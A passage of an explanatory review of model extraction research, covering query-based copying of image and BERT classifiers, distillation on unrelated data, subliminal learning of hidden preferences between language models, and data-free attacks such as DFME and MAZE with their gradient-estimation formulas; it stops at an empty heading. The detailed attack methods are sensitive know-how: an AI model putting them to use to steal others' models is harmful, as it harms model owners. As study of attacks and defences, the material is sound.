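In *Thieves on Sesame Street*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2020) used queries that resembled the target's training data even less than those in earlier image attacks. They sent sequences of randomly chosen words, with no grammar or meaning, to versions of BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of general text. They had trained these versions further for tasks such as judging sentiment and answering questions.

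The sequences still had to suit the task. In natural language inference, for example, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Two unrelated strings of words would nearly always get the answer "neither", so the researchers made the second string by changing a few words of the first, which produced a better mix of answers. The copies were somewhat less accurate than their targets, and sentences from Wikipedia generally worked better than random words.

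Random words worked as queries for copying text classifiers, although random pixels had failed for image classifiers, probably because individual words already have meaning for a pretrained language model. The word "awful" can affect a sentiment classifier's output even in a random sequence. A single pixel has no meaning on its own, and an image of random pixels contains none of the edges or shapes that an image network has learned to detect.

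### The retest by Atli and colleagues

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the *Knockoff Nets* attack and then removed some of its favourable conditions. They sent 100,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images to each of five targets. Three had the same tasks as before (objects, birds and retinas), and the other two classified traffic signs and CIFAR-10 images. Targets and copies were again ResNet-34 networks pretrained on ImageNet.

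The attack succeeded in four of the five cases. The copies reached 97% of the target's accuracy on objects and traffic signs, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 92% on birds. On retinas, the copy's accuracy was 53.5%, which is 75% of the target's 71.1%. Atli and colleagues attribute the weaker retina result to their target labelling the queries differently from the original target. The traffic sign result is the more impressive success because the target distinguished 43 kinds of sign and ImageNet has no matching classes. The researchers initially say that ImageNet has no classes matching CIFAR-10's either, but later acknowledge that the two datasets share families of classes.

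A separate experiment compared full posteriors with labels alone:

| Target | Classes | Target's accuracy | Copy from posteriors | Copy from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Retinas | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |

The results for copies trained on posteriors differ from those in the main retest, by as much as 17 points for CIFAR-10, and the paper doesn't explain why, so the two right-hand columns are best compared only with each other. Atli and colleagues conclude that returning only labels weakens the attack most when the target has many classes. The results for the object and bird models fit this conclusion, but the copy of the 43-class traffic sign model lost less than one point, while the copy of the ten-class CIFAR-10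 model lost 17.5. The paper nevertheless describes the loss for CIFAR-10 as low or zero. *Copycat CNN* got far better results from labels on similar classes, but it used some 30 times as many images and balanced the labels.

The choice of surrogate images mattered even more. When Atli and colleagues sent retina photographs to the other four targets, the resulting copies were poor, with between 3.9% and 41.9% accuracy. ImageNet photographs had given a partly successful copy of the retina classifier, although they too were unrelated to the target's training data. But ImageNet is varied, while retina photographs all look much alike. Orekondy and colleagues had found only small differences between ImageNet and OpenImages, and had similarly concluded that any large and diverse collection would do.

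Even ImageNet did not cover all classes equally. When the researchers sent it to the CIFAR-10 target, few of the photographs came back as "deer" or "horse". The copy's accuracy was 11 points below the target's on deer and 17 below on horses, but only two points below on cars. This is a milder form of the problem that had ruined the attack with random pixels, and Atli and colleagues suggest that an attacker might try to correct it by balancing the labels. (They also built a filter to recognize unrelated queries, which later work on defences took up.)

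### Different architectures and missing pretraining

A copy need not have the same architecture as its target. In *Knockoff Nets*, larger networks made better copies regardless of the target's architecture, and AlexNet, the oldest and simplest network tried, made the worst. Correia-Silva and colleagues found that AlexNet copies of their VGG-16 targets reached between 78.0% and 99.2% of the target's accuracy. Much of the shortfall was due to AlexNet itself, since in every task the copies reached at least 92.9% of the accuracy of an AlexNet trained on the target's own data and true labels.

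Atli and colleagues found a much larger loss when the target had no pretraining. For traffic signs and CIFAR-10, they built small targets with five and nine layers and trained them from scratch. They attacked these with pretrained copies of two designs:

| Target | Target's accuracy | ResNet-34 copy | VGG-16 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pretrained ResNet-34 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs, 5 layers from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
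| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

With pretrained targets, VGG-16 copies scored about five points lower than ResNet-34 copies. With targets trained from scratch, copies of both designs scored 20 to 37 points below the target. An architecture mismatch between two pretrained networks is therefore a small problem by comparison.

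### How much of the success came from ImageNet

In these experiments, the targets and the copies both started from ImageNet weights, and the queries were often ImageNet images too. Using ImageNet for the queries seems to matter least, because OpenImages worked almost as well. The shared starting weights could matter a great deal.

In an extreme case, the target's owner takes a pretrained ResNet-34, leaves its earlier layers as they are, and trains only the last layer. An attacker who has the same pretrained network can compute the features h(x) of any image. The only unknowns are the last layer's weights and biases, and each reply gives linear equations for how these differ between classes. Tramèr and colleagues had solved this problem for simple models. ResNet-34 has 512 features, so 513 suitable images would be enough to reproduce the target's posteriors on every input, to within rounding.

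What the images showed would not matter as long as the 513 vectors (h(x), 1) were linearly independent. A varied set of photographs would probably come close to meeting this condition. Retina photographs probably vary in only a few of the features, which would leave much of the last layer undetermined. This is consistent with how badly they worked as queries.

The real targets were harder to copy because their owners had also adjusted the earlier layers for the task, so their features differed from the public network's. But if those features had changed only a little, the copy already matched most of the target when its training began. It then had much less to learn from the target's replies than a network that also had to learn its features from them.

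The results for targets trained from scratch fit this explanation but don't prove it. Those targets also had fewer layers, a different design and lower accuracy, and any of these differences could have made them harder to copy with ImageNet photographs. For instance, a small network trained only on traffic signs may give erratic outputs for other photographs, which a copy can't easily learn.

The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) summarizes the retest as showing that the attack performs well provided that both models are pretrained. The retest does not support that condition for the copy, because every copy it tested was pretrained. *Copycat CNN* did not vary pretraining either.

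The evidence was better for language models. Krishna and colleagues trained a question-answering copy without pretraining, and replacing real questions with Wikipedia text or random words hurt its performance much more than it hurt that of the pretrained copies. They argued that pretraining gives the copy a good representation of language before it is trained on the target's replies, and that the spread of pretrained models had made this kind of extraction practical.

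## What distillation research found about training on unrelated inputs

The attacks of 2018 to 2020 left open how much a copy's performance depended on starting from the same pretrained weights as its target. Distillation researchers have approached this question with a different aim, often to shrink a model whose training data is lost or private. Since they control the target, they can query it as often as they like and choose how the copy is initialized, so they can change one factor at a time. They call the target the teacher and the copy the student. In *Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled Data*, Menghani and Ravi (2019) reported early evidence that a copy can learn from a target's replies to images from another distribution. They suggested that the target captures relationships between classes that extend beyond its training data.

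### Matching a function

*Knowledge distillation* (Beyer, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) describes distillation as function matching. The copy only has to give the same output as the target, so even a badly distorted image is useful, and a photograph of a house can help to copy an animal classifier.

Suppose one of the target's internal features responds to pairs of pointed shapes and raises the score for "cat". A copy that gives this feature the wrong weight will show the mistake only on images that activate the feature. Those images needn't show cats, and a photograph of a house with two gables might be enough. The surrogate inputs therefore have to activate the features that decide the task, but they don't have to be typical of it. For logistic regression, the corresponding requirement was that the queries span the input space. A copy of a deep network also has to learn the features themselves,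 so the requirement is harder to state exactly.

### How far the error can grow

There is a simple guarantee when the two distributions overlap. Let p(x) be the probability of an input x in the task and q(x) its probability in the surrogate data. Let e(x) be 1 if the copy and the target give x different labels, and 0 otherwise. If p(x) ≤ C·q(x) for every x, then

Σₓ p(x)·e(x) ≤ C · Σₓ q(x)·e(x)

because each term on the left is at most C times the matching term on the right. The copy's error on the task, measured as disagreement with the target, is therefore at most C times its error on the surrogate data. For continuous inputs, densities replace the probabilities and integrals replace the sums.

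Suppose the inputs fall into two regions, A and B. Region A holds 90% of the task inputs but only 10% of the surrogate inputs, and within each region the two kinds of input have the same distribution. Then C is 0.90/0.10 = 9, so a copy that disagrees with the target on 2% of surrogate inputs may disagree on as many as 18% of task inputs. This happens when all the disagreements fall in A. The copy then disagrees on 20% of the inputs in A, and 20% of 90% is 18%. If all the disagreements fall in B, the copy disagrees on only about 0.2% of task inputs.

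The surrogate error in the bound is the error on fresh surrogate inputs, which can be much higher than the error on the training inputs. When Beyer and colleagues experimented with flower photographs, copies trained on a fixed set of stored replies fitted those replies more closely than other copies did but were worse on new images.

If the task inputs never occur in the surrogate data, as with animals and house numbers, no finite C works and the copy's error could be as high as 100%. A very small overlap may not help either. When the surrogate data is uniform random noise, every possible image has some tiny probability, so C is finite, but it is so large that the bound still allows 100% error.

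Copies trained on such inputs have nevertheless worked, so their success must come from structure that the copy shares with the target. Whether a copy succeeds then depends on four conditions:

- coverage: the surrogate inputs activate the features, and draw out the classes, that matter for the task;
- informative replies: the target's outputs on those inputs reflect what it learned for the task;
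- similar generalisation: the copy's architecture or pretraining leads it to extend the replies to new inputs in much the way the target would;
- enough varied inputs: there are enough different replies to rule out copies that match the target only by accident.

A large number of replies from the target model can partly make up for the lack of posteriors, as millions did in *Copycat CNN*.

### Coverage of features

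Beyer and colleagues distilled a pet-breed classifier using three kinds of image. The target was a large 152-layer network, and the copy was a ResNet-50, which starts from random weights in their standard recipe. Photographs of pets worked best. ImageNet photographs came close or did as well, but sometimes needed much longer training. With photographs of food, the copy reached roughly 30% accuracy on pets, compared with about 3% for guessing among the 37 breeds.

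A shortage of images can't explain the poor result with food, because the food dataset has about 68,000 training images and the pet dataset has 3,312. The replies were posteriors in every case and the copy had the same design, so the remaining explanation is the content of the images. ImageNet's success is less surprising given that more than 120 of its classes are kinds of dog. The researchers found the same ranking of datasets when they distilled a model of indoor and outdoor scenes.

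A single photograph can supply enough varied inputs to train an accurate copy. In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) cut one large picture into many small crops, then rotated, sheared and recoloured them. They trained randomly initialised copies to match the target's posteriors on these crops. On CIFAR-10, the best copy reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for a copy trained on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 73.8% and 78.1%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a copy trained on crops of a busy city scene reached 69.0%, half a point below its target.

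The choice of picture made a large difference. In the next comparison, the target was always the same 40-layer network and the copy was a smaller one with 16 layers:

| Source picture | Copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Copy's accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 69.3% | 19.5% |
| Space telescope image | 88.2% | 39.7% |
| Bridge | 92.2% | 57.9% |
| City | 93.1% | 64.9% |
| Animals | 93.3% | 66.1% |

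Pictures crowded with detail generally worked better than sparse ones. Resolution mattered less, since the bridge picture had only 1.1 million pixels and the noise picture had 4.9 million. Noise worked much better on CIFAR-10 than the earlier failures with random pixels would suggest, but on ImageNet a copy trained on it stayed at 0.1% accuracy, no better than guessing.

Asano and Saeed also plotted the copy's internal features. The crops lay close together in the middle and the CIFAR-10 photographs lay around the outside, so the copy had to extrapolate from the crops to the photographs. (Such plots reduce many dimensions to two and can distort distances.) The images that most strongly activated the ImageNet copy's "panda" output were much like those that did so in an ordinary ImageNet network, although the copy's training data contained no pandas. The city picture presumably contained enough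 of the textures and shapes that the target uses to recognise a panda. *Mosaicking to Distill* (2021) describes the opposite case, in which out-of-domain images lack some important patterns and the copy doesn't learn how the target responds to them.

Sound recordings gave a similar result. Asano and Saeed used clips cut from a five-minute recording to distill a model that identifies six spoken languages. The copy reached 72.9% accuracy with clips from a news broadcast, 78.5% with clips from a recording of 11 Germanic languages, and 89.0% with the original model's own data. *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?* (2024) also reports successful distillation with unnatural synthetic images.

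### Coverage of classes

The target may assign only a few labels to a varied set of images. In *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020) sent 50,000 images of random noise to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which put 49,971 of them in one class and none in six of the ten classes. They argued that a surrogate dataset should produce about equally many examples of each label. Their method runs images from one or more unrelated datasets through the target and keeps each image only if its label still needs examples.

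The CIFAR-10 target was an AlexNet with 83.0% accuracy, and the copy was a network about half its size. The datasets had at most 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Surrogate dataset | Labels balanced | Copy's accuracy | With altered versions of the images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | No | 14.4% | 47.5% |
| Random noise | Yes | 31.3% | 67.4% |
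| SVHN | No | 40.5% | 72.3% |
| SVHN, filled up with TinyImageNet | Yes | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| TinyImageNet | No | 66.9% | not reported |
| TinyImageNet, filled up with SVHN | Yes | 70.6% | not reported |

Nayak and colleagues attribute the jump from 40.5% to 64.9% to balance. But they balanced the house-number images by adding TinyImageNet photographs, which are much more like CIFAR-10. Unbalanced TinyImageNet alone did slightly better than the balanced mixture, so most of the jump probably came from the new photographs. Balance added 17 points between the two noise rows, which are a fairer test because both use the same kind of image.

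Another fair test used only SVHN images, with targets that sorted digits or clothing into two groups. Across six dataset sizes for each target, balanced labels gave better copies in 10 of 12 comparisons. For clothing, the gain was between 1.7 and 5.0 points. Balance may matter more with many classes, because examples of both labels are easy to find when there are only two.

The researchers also fixed the dataset at about 10,000 images and varied how many of the ten CIFAR-10 classes it represented:

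| Classes represented | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from CIFAR-10 images | 19.6% | 34.5% | 46.1% | 58.9% | 71.2% |
| Copy from SVHN and TinyImageNet | 23.4% | 26.5% | 32.1% | 39.1% | 44.4% |

A copy that predicted only two of the ten classes could score at most about 20%. The copy trained on unrelated images with two labels scored 23.4%, so it must have correctly classified some images from the other eight. It could learn about those classes because the posteriors include a probability for every class, as in Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the missing 3s.

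With all ten classes present, the mismatch gap in the last column is 26.8 points at equal dataset size. The gap was much smaller with datasets of nearly 50,000 images and altered versions of each. A copy trained on the balanced mixture of SVHN and TinyImageNet then came within 2.6 points of the 81.8% that Nayak and colleagues report for a copy trained on CIFAR-10's own images. TinyImageNet may share some classes with CIFAR-10, so they also tried balancing SVHN with photographs of celebrity faces, and the copy still reached 75.9%.

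The method is cheap for someone who owns the target, but an attacker has to pay for every query, including those whose replies they discard. In the unbalanced noise set, one class came up once in 50,000 images. At that rate, collecting 5,000 examples of it would take about 250 million queries. The dataset sizes in these comparisons count only the images the researchers kept.

### The information in each reply

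Asano and Saeed varied the replies while keeping the crops, target and copy the same. With full posteriors, the copy reached 93.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 68.7% on CIFAR-100. With the top five posteriors it reached 93.0% and 64.7%, and with labels alone 91.9% and 60.8%. On ImageNet, labels alone gave 43.8%, compared with 69.0% for posteriors. Losing the posteriors tends to lower accuracy more when there are many classes, as Atli and colleagues had concluded from their attacks.

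Even full posteriors are useless if the target's outputs on unrelated inputs have nothing to do with the task. An ordinary classifier uses the same features on all inputs, but its owner can train it to behave differently outside its domain. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025) tested such a target, which classified CIFAR-10 images with 90.8% accuracy but STL-10 images with only 10.4%. A copy trained on the target's outputs for CIFAR-10 images reached 80.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a copy trained only on its outputs for STL-10 images reached 10.6%.

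The STL-10 images covered nearly all of CIFAR-10's classes, so the copy failed because the replies were misleading. The general argument for unrelated queries therefore depends on how people normally train classifiers, and an owner can train one differently. Extraction researchers later altered the replies to unrelated queries to find out how much those replies contribute.

### The number and variety of inputs

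Altering each image in many ways provides more points at which to compare the target and the copy. Nayak and colleagues raised their copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 40.5% to 72.3% by rotating, flipping and rescaling the SVHN images and adding noise to them, a larger gain than they got by balancing the labels with TinyImageNet. Asano and Saeed's CIFAR-100 copy improved from 55.1% to 68.7% when they also pasted pieces of some crops into others and had the target label the resulting collages, which don't resemble anything in particular.

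More source photographs help as well. Asano and Saeed distilled an ImageNet classifier with 10, 100 or 1,000 of its training images, and after 20 passes through the data the copies reached 13.3%, 25.1% and 52.4% accuracy. Cutting the photographs into small altered crops raised the first two results to 27.3% and 36.1% but lowered the third to 39.4%. With few photographs, the extra variety helped more than showing whole objects did.

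The paper also reports that crops of the city picture worked better than crops of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, but that comparison involves two different targets. When both copies had the same ResNet-50 target, the city picture still did remarkably well, giving 45.6% after 50 passes, but the 1,000 photographs did better, giving 50.9%.

These results required far more queries than most attackers could make. Beyer and colleagues found that a copy does best when it is trained on a newly altered version of each image on every pass and the target labels that exact version. Their longest run on ImageNet made 9,600 passes through 1.28 million images, which required about 12 billion replies. When they computed the target's replies once and reused them, the copy's accuracy stopped improving at a lower level. An attacker with 60,000 queries is much closer to the case where replies are reused. The distillation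 experiments show that unrelated inputs can contain enough information to train a good copy, but they do not establish how good a copy can be with few queries.

### A copy that generalises like its target

Asano and Saeed showed that a copy can learn from unrelated images without pretraining, which the extraction experiments up to 2020 had not tested for image classifiers. Pretraining may still save queries. When Beyer and colleagues distilled an ImageNet model with its own training images, a pretrained start improved the copy by more than two points in short runs, but the advantage had disappeared by 1,200 passes over the data. If the same holds for unrelated images, pretraining would matter most to an attacker with a small query budget.

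The copy's design affected the mismatch gap. On CIFAR-100, replacing the target's own images with crops of a single picture lowered accuracy by 4.3 points when target and copy were both wide 40-layer networks. The drop was 12.5 points with a VGG-19 target and a VGG-16 copy, and 14.6 points with a ResNet-56 target and a ResNet-20 copy. Asano and Saeed think large copies may be important for good results. They also tried vision transformers, which build in fewer assumptions about images than convolutional networks, and got at most 64% accuracy on ImageNet. These comparisons change the target along with the copy, or the type of network along with its size, so they don't isolate how the copy generalises as cleanly as the picture comparison isolated coverage.

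*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) provides more direct evidence. It trained and distilled networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then measured how often they agreed on images from other domains, such as pictures reduced to edges. For a VGG-19 target and a ResNet-18 copy, some distillation methods raised agreement on the edge pictures from 12% to 30% or more. Matching the target on photographs thus made the copy more like it on a different kind of image. They still disagreed on most of the edge pictures, so this effect alone doesn't produce a faithful copy.

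### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues trained a copy of a small digit classifier using inputs and outputs unrelated to the task. The classifier had 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning. They trained the target on MNIST using only the ten digit outputs. The copy started from the same random weights as the target and learned to match only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), it then classified real digits with over 50% accuracy.

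The extra outputs share their hidden layers with the digit outputs. Training the target to read digits changed those layers, which also changed the extra outputs, even though nobody trained them directly. Training the copy to match those changes pushed its hidden layers in a similar direction.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this, for the simple case in which target and copy start from the same weights θ₀ and each takes one small training step. Let Δ be the target's step, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on some input x with respect to the weights. The target's step changes those outputs by about JΔ. If the copy minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the target's, its own step is

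Δ′ = η·JᵀJ·Δ

where η is a small positive number. The product of the two steps is then

Δ · Δ′ = η · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The copy therefore never moves against the target's direction, whatever x is. Since the target stepped in the direction that reduces its training loss, the copy's step, to a first approximation, also reduces that loss or at worst leaves it unchanged. The copy makes no progress if JΔ is zero, meaning that training didn't change the target's outputs on x. The queries therefore need to include inputs on which training changed the target's outputs, but those inputs don't have to resemble the training data.

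Real training takes many steps, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the alignment lasts. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the digit experiment 100 times and got an average accuracy of 55.3%, with single runs between 26% and 76%. The copy's updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps. When they removed this component from those steps, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the copy matched the extra outputs just as well. They left the harmful components on the other steps in place, so the intervention did somewhat more than cancel the alignment.

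The effect depends on the copy and its target having the same starting point. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) got 75.2% accuracy with the same starting weights and 9.5% with different ones. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) also found that classical and quantum copies followed their targets over a wide range of training settings when copy and target started from the same point.

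In the digit experiment, a copy with its own random start could hardly have done better than chance, because its training gave it no information about which of its ten digit outputs stands for which digit. Shuffling those outputs gives an equally likely set of starting weights and leaves the training unchanged, so the average accuracy over all starts is exactly 10%. An attacker who copies a classifier doesn't have this problem, because the copy trains on the target's class predictions. This experiment is therefore no evidence that ordinary extraction needs a shared start, and the copies that Asano and Saeed trained from random weights show that it doesn't.

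Li and colleagues also found that the copy learned more from noise than from real MNIST digits, the reverse of what usually happens in larger image networks. They attribute this to noise activating a wider range of features. Their network had a single hidden layer, a kind that Tramèr and colleagues had copied with random inputs in 2016.

An outside attacker rarely knows a target's initial weights unless they came from a public pretrained network, as in *Knockoff Nets* and the retest by Atli and colleagues. The theorem gives a reason to expect that the shared ImageNet weights helped the attacks in both studies, but it covers only small changes from those weights, so it can't be used to estimate how much they helped.

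Experiments with language models also tested whether a shared start is necessary. Cloud and colleagues gave a target model a preference for an animal and had it write lists of numbers. A copy trained on the lists acquired the preference, but the effect did not appear between models with different starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested many more pairs of models, mostly small open models called Pythia. They counted a training run as a success if the copy's preference was stronger than in every control run. When the target and copy came from the same model, 97% of runs succeeded, and the probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% succeeded and the median increase was 0.8 points. Some transfer can therefore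 occur without a shared start, but the effect was usually tiny.

The result changed when the copy received the target's full probabilities for the next word instead of written numbers. Preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and sharing a starting point gave no consistent advantage. But the full probabilities cover animal names, even where the text never mentions animals. Tang and colleagues tested a variant that used only the target's ten most likely words at each position and excluded animal names from training. The effect then shrank sharply between copies of the same model and nearly vanished when a small Pythia model taught a larger one. Models without a shared starting point had learned the preference mainly from outputs directly about it, just as an ordinary attacker learns a classifier's task from its class probabilities.

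## 2020 to 2024: where mismatched data fails, and synthetic queries as a replacement

Truong and colleagues tested how well an attacker could extract a model using mismatched images, with at most 50,000 distinct inputs. Some surrogate datasets worked almost as well as the target's own training data, but others failed badly. Because of these failures, they proposed an attack that generates its own queries and needs no surrogate dataset.

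### The surrogate-dataset experiment

One target classified CIFAR-10 photographs and the other classified SVHN house numbers, and both returned posteriors over ten classes. The researchers tried four temperatures and two learning-rate schedules when training the copies. They describe their result for a CIFAR-10 target queried with SVHN as the best across all these settings, but a real attacker might be unable to tell which setting was best.

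| Surrogate dataset | Copy of the CIFAR-10 target (95.5%) | Copy of the SVHN target (96.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | not tested |
| SVHN | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| SVHN, five digits only | not tested | 96.1% |
| MNIST | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

For the CIFAR-10 target, the mismatch gap is 1.7 points with CIFAR-100 queries, 28.6 with SVHN and 58.0 with MNIST. The copy made with noise does no better than guessing. For the SVHN target, the gap is 0.3 points with CIFAR-10 queries, 6.8 with MNIST and 12.2 with noise.

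The researchers also varied the mismatch gradually by blending CIFAR-10 images, pixel by pixel, with images from SVHN or MNIST. The copy's accuracy fell as the SVHN or MNIST share of the blend grew. They ran this test only on the CIFAR-10 target.

Truong and colleagues concluded that the success of extraction depends largely on how complex the target's task is, and that for complex tasks the surrogate data must be similar to the target's training data. Later papers often repeat the second conclusion without the first. For example, a table in *DiMEx* (2026) lists the need for semantically similar public data as the main limitation of Knockoff Nets.

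### Task difficulty or the choice of images

The gap is 28.6 points when the target is trained on CIFAR-10 and queried with SVHN images, but only 0.3 points when the datasets are swapped. The distance between the datasets is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference alone. The swap makes the target's task easier, and it also replaces surrogate images of digits with photographs of many kinds of object, which probably activate a wider range of features.

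The rows for noise and MNIST separate the two because they use the same surrogate images with different targets. Noise gave 84.1% on house numbers and 10.0% on CIFAR-10, so the target matters. MNIST is a less clean comparison because its handwritten digits belong to the same ten classes as the house numbers.

It is harder to say whether the targets differ in difficulty. Truong and colleagues did not measure difficulty separately. They call the SVHN task much simpler because noise is enough to copy it, which is circular if simplicity is also supposed to explain why noise is enough. Ordinary training provides better evidence, and it suggests that SVHN's house numbers are the easier task. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, reached 96.5% on SVHN with LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, while Nayak and colleagues reached only 83.0% on CIFAR-10 with the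 larger AlexNet.

Difficulty is only part of the explanation, however. For the SVHN target, querying with CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles produced a better copy than querying with MNIST's digits, at 96.0% against 89.5%. SVHN also consists of digits, so a shared subject does not explain the difference.

Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, provide a wider test. They ran the Knockoff Nets attack on four targets, using the surrogate dataset's training images as queries, and also tried noise:

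| Target's training data | Target's accuracy | Surrogate dataset | Copy from surrogate dataset | Copy from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.3% | CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 77.7% |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 97.4% | CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | CIFAR-100 | 82.6% | 10.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.0% | MNIST | 47.3% | 37.6% |

Kariyappa and colleagues trained no copies on in-distribution data, so the table shows how far each copy fell short of its target rather than the mismatch gap. Even so, the results don't fit the idea that task difficulty decides the outcome. They count Fashion-MNIST among the simpler datasets, yet its copy, trained on MNIST digits, was by far the worst of the four made with surrogate images. They attribute this to the visual difference between digits and clothing. But traffic signs also look quite different from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10,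 and a copy trained on those photographs matched the traffic-sign target well. A more likely reason is that MNIST images are all much alike, with light strokes on a dark background, so they activate few of the features that distinguish a shirt from a coat.

The traffic-sign result is also evidence against the claim that hard tasks need similar data. This target was not easy to copy, since noise queries were nearly useless, but querying it with photographs of unrelated things produced a copy with 92% of its accuracy.

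CIFAR-100 was the only surrogate dataset that worked well on the CIFAR-10 target in the experiment by Truong and colleagues. They attribute this to the two datasets' common origin in Tiny Images, but CIFAR-100 also has similar content, including animals and vehicles. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) lists results for a Knockoff Nets attack that used only the 40 CIFAR-100 classes least related to CIFAR-10, such as furniture, food containers and trees. The CIFAR-10 target had 82.5% accuracy. The copy reached 65.7%, and with just ten of those classes it reached 46.6%. A common origin is therefore not enough to make a surrogate dataset work well, although some of the loss may be due to the number of images, since the 40 classes hold 20,000 training images and the ten hold 5,000.

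Training methods also affect these figures. Truong and colleagues came within 2.0 points of their CIFAR-10 target using CIFAR-100 images, while Kariyappa and colleagues fell 9.7 points short of theirs. With house numbers, Nayak and colleagues had reached 72.3%, compared with 66.6%, by adding altered versions of the images.

Query images similar to the training data thus help most when the attacker has few queries and would otherwise use a narrow set of images. A poor set of images hurts extraction more when the task is difficult, but varied photographs can still work.

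### Training a generator to produce the queries

Truong and colleagues proposed an alternative, DFME (data-free model extraction), that uses no surrogate dataset. A second neural network, the generator G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z) to send to the target. Kariyappa and colleagues developed a very similar method, MAZE, at about the same time.

The attacker alternates between two kinds of training. In one, the copy S learns to match the target V on the generator's images. In the other, the generator's weights change so that its images cause more disagreement between S and V. If L measures the disagreement, the whole procedure is

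min over S, max over G, of E[ L( V(G(z)), S(G(z)) ) ]

where E is the average over random z. An image on which the copy already matches the target has little left to teach it. As the copy improves, the generator has to find new images on which it is still wrong.

The difficulty is in training the generator. Ordinary training requires the gradient of L, which says how the disagreement would change if each pixel changed slightly. Calculating it requires the target's parameters, which the attacker can't see. Both methods estimate it from replies. The attacker shifts the image x by a tiny amount ε in a random direction u of length 1, queries the target again, and sees how much L has changed. With m such directions and d numbers in the image, the estimate is

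ĝ = (d/m) · Σᵢ [ (L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)) / ε ] · uᵢ

The factor d is needed because a random direction captures, on average, only 1/d of the gradient. Suppose an image has two pixels and the true gradient is (3, 4). The slope is then 3 along (1, 0) and 4 along (0, 1). The estimate from both directions is (2/2) · [3·(1, 0) + 4·(0, 1)] = (3, 4), which is exact. The first direction alone gives (2/1) · 3·(1, 0) = (6, 0), which is wrong but still within 90 degrees of the true gradient.

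A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a few directions give only a very rough estimate of the gradient. Directly estimating the gradient for the generator's millions of weights would be even less accurate. The attacker therefore estimates the gradient for the image and calculates the rest exactly, which is possible because the attacker controls the generator.

Each gradient estimate takes m + 1 queries per image, where m is the number of directions sampled. Kariyappa and colleagues used ten directions, and about 69% of their queries went into training the generator rather than the copy. Truong and colleagues used one direction in their method, DFME, which reduced the share to 29%. With one direction, DFME needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 20 million with ten.

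A single direction is enough because its estimate never points the wrong way. If g is the true gradient, then for a small enough step

ĝ · g = d · (g · u)² ≥ 0

Each step is nearly random but tends to increase the disagreement, and the small gains add up over many steps. Truong and colleagues checked this by reversing the estimate at random half the time, and the copy's accuracy never rose above 20%. Kariyappa and colleagues gave MAZE the exact gradient for comparison. This improved the copies by 3.8% on average at reduced query budgets and made a negligible difference at 30 million queries.

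The choice of L had a larger effect. MAZE used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual distillation loss. DFME used the sum of absolute differences between the logits of the target and the copy:

L(x) = Σᵢ |vᵢ − sᵢ|

Truong and colleagues argue that the divergence stops being useful for training the generator once the copy is good. Suppose the target's probability for class i is (1 + δᵢ) times the copy's. Each term in the gradient of the divergence is then roughly proportional to δᵢ, so it vanishes as the two models converge. With the absolute difference, the corresponding term is multiplied by +1 or −1, however close the logits are. They offer this as a justification, not a full proof, but their results agree with it. DFME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.1% with the absolute difference to 76.7% with the divergence.

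The target returns probabilities, so the attacker first has to recover the logits:

vᵢ ≈ log pᵢ − (1/K) · Σⱼ log pⱼ

The logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus a number that is the same for every class. Subtracting the average log probability therefore recovers the logits if the true logits average zero. In three networks Truong and colleagues examined, the average logit was within 0.00002 of zero. When they skipped the subtraction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 73.2%.

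### What the generator achieved

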